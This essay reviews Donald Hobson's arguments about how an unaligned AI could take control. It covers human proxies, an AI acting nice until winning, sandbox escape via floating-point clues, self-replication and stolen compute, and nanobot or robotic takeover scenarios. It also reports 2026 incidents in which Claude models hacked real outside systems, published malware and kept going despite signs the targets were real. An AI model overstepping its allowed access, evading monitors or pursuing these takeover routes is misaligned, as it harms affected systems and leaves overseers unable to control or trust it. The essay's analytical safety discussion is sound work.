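Hobson suggested trying to persuade a rock. You are much smarter than the rock, but it "remains supremely unconvinced". A target must be complex enough to be convinced, just as sophisticated malware can't run on a simple analogue circuit. Dogs can't follow a philosophical argument, but they can learn many things with years of training. Someone tugging at a bone isn't applying humanity's full intellect, unlike a company that uses statistics to get more clicks on its adverts. Adults also rule out some of the fastest ways to get a toy from a small child, such as telling a story about terrifying monsters inside it, because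 these methods might count as child abuse.

This rebuts the comparison with a dog. If anything, it implies that people are easier targets, since they can respond to arguments, promises and lies that a dog would not understand. But it doesn't show how far a superintelligence could exceed the best human persuaders. The complexity that lets people follow a clever argument also lets them distrust it, ask a friend, or remember being tricked before.

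*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a later LessWrong post, takes up this difficulty. In a conversation it recounts, a friend argued that a hacker can take over a computer in a moment, but society adapts and pushes back when somebody finds a new way to exploit it. The reply was that some historical figures did gain enormous power, so an AI could pick several human proxies and help them take over a country. A commenter on the post imagined an AI that was likeable but not necessarily very clever, with talented people becoming attached to it and seeking power on its behalf.

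Using several proxies could greatly improve an AI's chance of success. If each proxy had a 10 percent chance and the attempts were independent, ten proxies would give a 65 percent chance that at least one succeeded. But the attempts would hardly be independent, because exposing one proxy would put everybody on guard against the rest. Historical figures who took over countries are also a biased sample, since many more people have tried than have succeeded. Their examples do show that persuading and coordinating some people can be enough, so an AI wouldn't need unlimited powers of persuasion.

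### Newton, Archimedes and a function with two inputs

Barak and Edelman's broadest argument is that individual intelligence has not limited human achievement since language developed. They compare this to computing, where any machine above a certain threshold of complexity can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Language, printing and the internet let people combine their minds. The scientific revolution and what followed multiplied economic output about 10,000-fold, although people still had the same brains as hunter-gatherers. Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and could build on more of other people's work.

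Hobson called this "a surprising claim". He said progress depends on intelligence and on other resources, such as books and computers. Over history, intelligence has stayed nearly constant while those resources grew, so the historical record shows only that more resources help at a human level of intelligence. It doesn't rule out that intelligence was a bottleneck, or show what a mind smarter than any human's could do.

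Let *I* be intelligence, with the human level set to 1, and let *R* be other resources. Progress might equal *R*, *I* × *R*, or *I*² × *R*. All three formulas fit history equally well, because *I* has always been 1. If *I* rises to 10, they give *R*, 10*R* and 100*R*. This is Hobson's strongest reply, and it defeats the inference from history. But it leaves his side with no more evidence than the other, since the same history can't show that progress depends on *I* at all.

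How much power intelligence brings also depends on whether it can substitute for other resources. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* argues that the constraint is often knowledge. A student who reached the frontier of physics with 20 textbooks would not become superhuman by reading 200, and Edison tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb. If each discovery needs a fixed number of experiments, raising *I* won't help much until somebody has done them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Understanding AI interviewed, replied that a smarter designer could choose designs that tolerate uncertainty and need less testing. That seems right for some inventions, but better design wouldn't tell an AI what a particular army has in its warehouses.

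### Humans and other animals

The usual evidence that *I* matters is that humans rule over chimpanzees. *How Smart Are Humans?*, another LessWrong post, suggests that language may explain most of this. Perhaps humans are only about 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates but have an inborn ability to use complex language, which lets each generation build on the last. A species can acquire language only once, so AI might produce geniuses but nothing godlike. The post cites "feral" humans, who grew up among animals and seemed not much better at solving problems than the animals.

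Hobson answered that communication is an aspect of intelligence and "takes place in the brain not the kidneys". He asked whether a monkey with perfect communication but no other improvement could learn calculus, and doubted that brains contain a clear boundary between communication and everything else. He compared a feral human to a modern supercomputer playing Pong, though he admitted that the gap is not that big. He argued that a human brain can run many more complicated programs than an animal's but needs the right training, and wrote that the intelligence of a human trained "in a nutty cult" is useless.

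As the Pong comparison shows, feral children tell us little about what humans can become, and the evidence about them is limited anyway. Genie, a girl raised in isolation until she was 13, never developed a first language, and when she was 14 some researchers estimated her mental age at between five and eight. But she had also suffered severe abuse, so nobody can separate the effect of lacking language from the effects of the abuse.

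The stronger form of the cultural view doesn't depend on such children. Readers of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* cite Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, which argues that people owe their dominance to learning from one another over many generations. In some tests chimpanzees have better working memory than humans. European explorers often died for lack of local knowledge in places where local people lived comfortably, and some isolated societies lost the ability to make complex things such as boats when their populations shrank too far. Another reader quotes the writer David Chapman, who points out that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, though they should have gained power sooner if brains alone were enough.

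Hobson accepts in his reply that culture played a large part, since his supercomputer still needed somebody to write its programs, but this doesn't mean that brains were unimportant. In 2025 he remarked that many animals copy each other and have something like culture, yet the gap between human tools and the animals' "basically pointy sticks" is vast. Something about humans must allow culture to accumulate.

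Researchers disagree about what sets human intelligence apart. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025), Pothos and Widdows argue that many animals have all its essential ingredients except complex language. Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique* describes a study that attributes the difference to a general increase in how much information people can handle, rather than to any single trait. This explanation fits Hobson's view better because capacity can increase again, whereas language can't be acquired twice, but it doesn't establish how much power another increase would bring.

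Even if culture explains the whole human lead, AI may still be dangerous because, as one commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?* pointed out, it could pass on knowledge far better than people can. A human expert takes decades to train and can't hand over her skills intact, whereas a copy of an AI starts with everything the original knew. The post's author agreed that unchecked AI would end up with most of the power on Earth, but thought the source of its advantage would affect how people could control it. If the danger came from many near-human AIs pooling what they knew, developers could stop the copies from communicating and still get useful work from each one.

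## How an unaligned AI could take control, and how likely Hobson thinks catastrophe is

Hobson's comments, many of which appear in *All of Donald Hobson's Comments + Replies*, suggest several ways an unaligned AI could take control. People might not notice it in time, it might spread to computers its makers don't control, or it might build machines that do its work without humans. Hobson doesn't seem to have combined these ideas into a single scenario, and none of his post titles from 2022 to early 2025 indicates a complete takeover story.

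### Noticing in time

In *When do brains beat brawn in chess* (2023), a blogger called titotal tested how far extra resources can make up for lower intelligence by playing against Stockfish 14, a chess program rated about 3549, with some of its pieces removed. The best human player, Magnus Carlsen, was rated 2853, and titotal estimated their own rating at about 1100. They won nine games out of ten when Stockfish played without its queen, about half when it played without two bishops, and about 2 percent when it played without one rook. Titotal concluded that humanity might likewise beat a cleverer AI if it caught the AI early, while the AI still depended on human electricity and on servers that missiles could destroy, and while the world's armies could act together.

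Hobson doubted that people would realise early on that the AI existed, or that they would work together against it. He asked what was stopping somebody from firing a missile at GPT-4's servers right then. As far as he knew, OpenAI hadn't published their location. It didn't want them hit, because it thought its AI was safe and useful. The owner of a dangerous AI would protect it for the same reason, as long as they believed it was harmless. This is a good reply to the missile argument, though it doesn't cover an AI that has already done obvious damage. Another reader expected any AI "worthy of the name" to act nice until it was already winning.

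The chess result also depended on which program was playing. Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent will play perfectly, so it doesn't set traps that would catch an amateur. LeelaQueenOdds, a later program built to play without its queen, does set them. In March 2025 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimated that a human would need a rating of about 2550 in fast games on the website Lichess to break even with it. titotal's rating there was 1200, which under the standard rating formula gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(1350/400)), or about one point in 2,400 games. Nobody knows what the equivalent of a queen would be in a real conflict, but an advantage that is decisive against one AI may be worth little against another that has trained for the situation.

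On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone asked why governments don't treat the development of a rogue superintelligence like that of a superweapon. Hobson answered that "distinguishing it from benign, not superintelligent AI is really hard". In his example, FBI agents looking at the outputs of a big computer couldn't tell whether it was running a rogue superintelligence or the next DALL-E (OpenAI's image generator), because a superintelligence would trick them until it was too late. They would have to read the code before anyone ran it, but many people write such code, much of it is illegible, and even its programmer might not know what it would do. The argument is strongest for a sudden jump, because in a gradual takeoff investigators would probably see weaker systems misbehave first.

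People might also look inside the AI. In 2025 Hobson agreed that before an AI competently carried out a harmful act, it would contain a fairly detailed simulation of that act. He doubted that people would read the simulation in time, because the AI might already have acted to prevent that, it would consider a huge number of possible actions, and its simulations might be very hard to understand. Even in the best case, with a virtual camera that could go anywhere in a perfect simulation, people could miss subtle harm because "the world is a big place". Software could search much more of the simulation than a person could, but somebody would first have to specify what harm looks like.

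A cautious developer might keep the AI in a sealed environment. Hobson discussed this with David Dalrymple, an alignment researcher who posts as davidad. Hobson thought that even a sealed program could learn about its hardware from rounding errors. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. So if eight processors each add up part of a list, the error in the total can reveal how they divided the work. Dalrymple replied that binary arithmetic is so natural that alien computers probably use it too, so finding it would reveal little. Hobson answered that each small design choice reveals a few more bits, though he didn't know how many an AI would need.

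Containment failed in 2026 for a much simpler reason: a misconfiguration had left an internet connection open. In September, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed the fourth, which dated from January and was discovered only in August. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as serious.

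This supports Hobson's doubts about whether people would notice a misbehaving AI, especially as Anthropic found that none of the models had tried to hide what they were doing. One kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the worst incident because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. But new monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably in Anthropic's tests. Once Anthropic knew about the incidents, it notified those affected and gave the evaluator METR wide access to investigate. The incidents provide little evidence about whether rival companies and governments would work together against an AI that was resisting them.

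### Autonomous replication

An AI that could copy itself to new computers and obtain the money and computing power to keep running would be hard to switch off. *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication*, a 2024 essay from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, suggests that an AI could pay for further copies once it can reliably earn more than the cost of renting a suitable chip, say, $1 an hour.

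Suppose each copy costs $1 an hour to run and earns $1.10, and a new copy can support itself once somebody pays for its first hour. The number of copies then grows by 10 percent an hour, and one copy becomes about nine million in a week. If each copy earns only 99 cents an hour, the population shrinks. The copies could not keep growing this fast for long because they would run out of customers, so the essay expects their number to level off. One reader added that companies would run their own fleets of AI agents, and that this competition would push the price of AI work down towards the cost of computing, leaving independent copies with almost no profit.

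Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, also found the threat unconvincing for AI around human level. The copies would have to survive on the fringes of society and constantly evade attempts to shut them down. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading labs' models with far less computing power. Ngo agreed that superintelligences could do this, but he worried more about the millions of possibly misaligned models that companies would deploy on purpose, some of them to do AI research.

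Hobson replied that the copies might have more computing power than the labs, especially if the labs obeyed the law and the copies stole whatever they could. He thought an AI that was good at hacking could perhaps take over more than 90 percent of the internet. He said the point about the models that companies deploy amounted to arguing that replicating AI can't destroy the world if the labs do it first. He compared it to a man who says a snake bite won't kill him because his hand grenade will, and then pulls the pin. He thought people have to deal with both dangers.

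He is right that one danger doesn't cancel another, and theft does get around the lack of customers. But a large share of the internet may be less useful than it sounds, because most of it consists of phones, laptops and office servers. Suppose an AI controlled a million gaming computers, each doing 10^13 operations a second. If they could share the work perfectly, they would match GPT-3's training run in about nine hours and Grok 4's in about 19 months. In practice it would take longer, because training requires chips to exchange results constantly and home connections are far slower than the cables inside a data centre. Hobson's point about stolen computing therefore depends partly on his belief that GPT-3's compute would be enough with the right algorithm. If superintelligence takes much more than that, the AI would need large data centres, whose owners have good reason to notice and can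 turn off the power.

Another reader pointed out that an AI this good at hacking could steal the labs' progress instead of doing its own research. Someone else thought the main danger would come if humanity tried to slow AI down, because the labs might stop while the replicating AI carried on.

The 2026 incidents show that AI already has some of the hacking ability this requires. According to Anthropic, the models worked for 10 to 34 hours at a time. Claude Mythos 5, the most worrying of them, published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. It also tried to get money online to pay for something it needed, failed, and found a free alternative. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

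But these models were trying to finish exercises people had set them. Each worked alone, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the task and no attempt to coordinate with other agents. They also ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models. The incidents make Hobson's assumption about hacking more plausible, but they aren't examples of an AI trying to preserve or copy itself. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

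The mistaken belief in a simulation may not explain everything either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 had internet access by design and still took unauthorised actions. Jack Clark reports in the newsletter Import AI that academic researchers have built a prototype AI program that replicates across computers and runs on their hardware.

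Even widespread replication might not give an AI control of the world. One reader of the 2024 essay thought such an AI could wreck the internet and the banking system, but that humans would lose control only if robots were also common. Without robots, an AI would still need people to run the power stations and make the chips.

### Nanobots and robotic industry

Nanobots, hypothetical machines the size of molecules, could in principle do that work. Hobson wrote that "the optimum answer involves some kind of nanobot" for all sorts of goals, unless some even more magical technology exists. This was in a discussion about health with someone who wanted AI to recommend better food and didn't like the idea of swallowing nanobots. Hobson compared asking for better food to asking an AI for new shoes when it could have provided a car. An AI limited to choosing food would have to ignore almost every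 arrangement of atoms that physics allows, including bodies that resist viruses, cancer and bullets.

The same reasoning applies to an AI with bad goals, because precise control over matter would help it get more of almost anything. This shows only that nanobots would be useful. The AI would still have to find a working design and get somebody or something to build the first ones.

Nanobots also appear in another exchange between Hobson and Dalrymple, about a safety plan that requires people to specify what counts as a catastrophe. Hobson asked whether the AI had to prevent catastrophe forever or only for a fixed time, such as the ten years until people turned it off. To illustrate "forever", he imagined the AI foreseeing a future in which nanobots disassemble everything and self-replicating machines build computers. Dalrymple said "it's the latter", apparently meaning the fixed time. Hobson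 was using the nanobots to test a definition, not making a forecast. Elsewhere he saw problems with time limits, since an AI could build a successor without one, or keep working after its deadline in case its clock was wrong.

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* sets out what nanobots would have to do in the usual story of an AI takeover. They would have to stay hidden until the AI was ready, then act too quickly for people to retaliate. They would have to keep the AI running without human workers and provide it with computers that didn't depend on a few vulnerable data centres. All of this would require enormous numbers of nanobots, so they would also have to copy themselves. A machine with the mass of a bacterium, about 10^−15 kilograms, would need 60 doublings to become a tonne of machines. That would take two and a half days if each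 doubling took an hour, or two months if each took a day, provided that the machines never ran short of energy or materials.

Several writers have criticised this picture, though they weren't answering Hobson. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* argues that an AI may learn from much less data than people need but still needs some, and that someone would have to do new experiments to find out how a nanobot's parts interact with each other and with their surroundings. Hobson's comparison with AIXI doesn't answer this objection, because even an ideal learner couldn't find measurements in Wikipedia that nobody has made.

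A reader who disagreed pointed out that engineers don't have to predict everything. The flow of water inside a pipe can be chaotic, but the tap still works. An AI could look for designs made of unusually predictable parts, and would need only one. The essay's author answered that finding such reliable designs takes many experiments, as it did for the transistor. The AI could run many at once, but that helps less when each depends on the previous result. If a project needed 200 successive rounds and each took three days in the laboratory, it would last 600 days even if the AI did all its thinking instantly.

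The material is another difficulty. Living cells show that microscopic machines can copy themselves, but the nanobots in these stories are supposed to be much better than cells, and one popular idea is to make them from diamond-like materials. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a computational physicist asks whether this idea is a deadly threat or a dead end. Building such machines would mean putting atoms in place mechanically. A microscopic machine also can't keep one part much hotter than another, and one that needed a rare element would be hard to supply outside a factory. In *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, GiveWell, a charity evaluator, is highly uncertain whether anyone could make self-replicating machines capable of consuming the Earth's resources. It adds that somebody would have to design them deliberately, which makes an accident less likely but offers little reassurance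 if the designer is an unaligned AI.

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that such scenarios depend on an industry that can run without people. In its scenario without nanotech, the AI gains control of one country through human puppets, uses robots to build more robots, and attacks the rest of the world once it no longer needs human workers. Chip factories are the hardest part, and the author guesses that building the industry might take around a year. An AI could also rule without robots by forcing people to work for it.

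The scenario avoids speculative physics but requires extreme growth. The author says the robotic industry would have to become comparable in size to the world economy. A country with 1 percent of world output would need nearly seven doublings, or one about every eight weeks. By Christiano's definition, a single doubling within a year already counts as an explosion. The author also admits that such an industry would be difficult to hide. Nanobots would let an AI prepare in secret, but the robotic version works only if nobody notices or nobody is willing to attack.

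### Hobson's pessimism and hopes

Hobson doesn't seem to have published a probability of catastrophe, though he has used figures that could be mistaken for one. They come from a comparison of AI safety research with preventing nuclear war, in which P(FAI) is the probability of a "friendly" AI that shares human values. He imagined that a nuclear war was certain unless somebody prevented it, that it would halve the number of people who lived to see superintelligence, and that almost everything of value would come afterwards. Safety research could raise P(FAI) by one percentage point. Preventing the war was better if P(FAI) was already 0.99 (0.99 against 0.5), and safety research was better if P(FAI) was 0 (0.005 against 0).

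Hobson gave only those two cases, but the break-even point follows from his assumptions. If *p* is the existing probability of a friendly AI, preventing war is worth *p* and safety research is worth 0.5 × (*p* + 0.01). These are equal when *p* is 0.01, so in this invented world AI safety should come first only if the chance of a friendly AI is below 1 percent. Neither 0 nor 0.99 is his estimate for the real world.

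He also said it was "fairly common" to believe that humanity is heading for "probable doom". He said people who believe this would accept any AI that offered something better than paperclips, a reference to a thought experiment in which an AI turns the world into paperclips. He was explaining why many effective altruists might accept a benevolent but overly controlling AI. He may share the belief, but he didn't say so in the comment.

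Hobson's more direct statements are pessimistic but allow that alignment could succeed. In 2025 he described alignment as "theoretically solvable, (probably)" but not currently solved. He added that almost any argument for alignment failure has to assume that the programmers don't make a giant breakthrough at the last minute. His own warnings therefore assume no such breakthrough, and he didn't say how likely one was.

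Hobson objected to a proposal to make AI safe by making it like a human, because the human mind is complicated and poorly understood, and "safety degrades fast with respect to errors". An AI that was very close to human, compared with all possible minds, might still resemble a patient in a mental institution who produced paranoid theories millions of times faster than any person. If its developers made it smarter, it would eventually be sane enough to do useful AI research while its alignment plan was still insane. A human team can remove a dangerous colleague, or stop a member from becoming "world king". He expected the proposal to produce an AI that was "arguably kind of humanlike in some ways" and took over the world.

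This is in tension with his relaxed view of copying errors in uploads. The two views are partly compatible, because an upload starts as a copy of a particular sane person, whereas developers trying to imitate humanity in general would have to find the sane and ethical minds among many others. But if small errors are so dangerous, he should also worry about a slightly damaged upload that people then make smarter.

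Hobson also did not think that perfect imitations of people would guarantee success. When somebody suggested that uploads in a simulation could spend thousands of subjective years working on alignment, he replied that the simulated people might create an unfriendly superintelligence for much the same reasons as real people. In another comment he considered an AI company that expected to build AGI by 2027 and would follow his plan only if it delayed it by no more than three months. He would first ask how the company was building AGI, in case the answer gave him an idea. If it didn't, he jokingly proposed sabotage, with a free bar for the programmers and electric shocks for the AI big enough to set the data centre on fire.

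Still, he has kept looking for solutions. In one comment he suggested letting an AI act only through channels that people had deliberately built for it, such as the wires and motors of a robot body, and not through accidental flaws in its hardware. But he acknowledged that one person might connect A to B and another B to C, until there was a route from A to Z that nobody wanted or knew about.

Hobson has also considered powerful tools that have no goals of their own. In 2025 he pointed out that an incredibly fast program for solving logical puzzles could prove theorems when combined with a proof checker, or design efficient wings when combined with an airflow simulator. Its operators would get some of the benefits of superintelligence without building an agent. He had argued earlier, however, that once someone built a capable agent, it would beat such tools.

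In February 2025 Hobson published a post called "Hopeful hypothesis, the Persona Jukebox". The title gives no odds for the hypothesis, but it suggests that he does not consider catastrophe certain.
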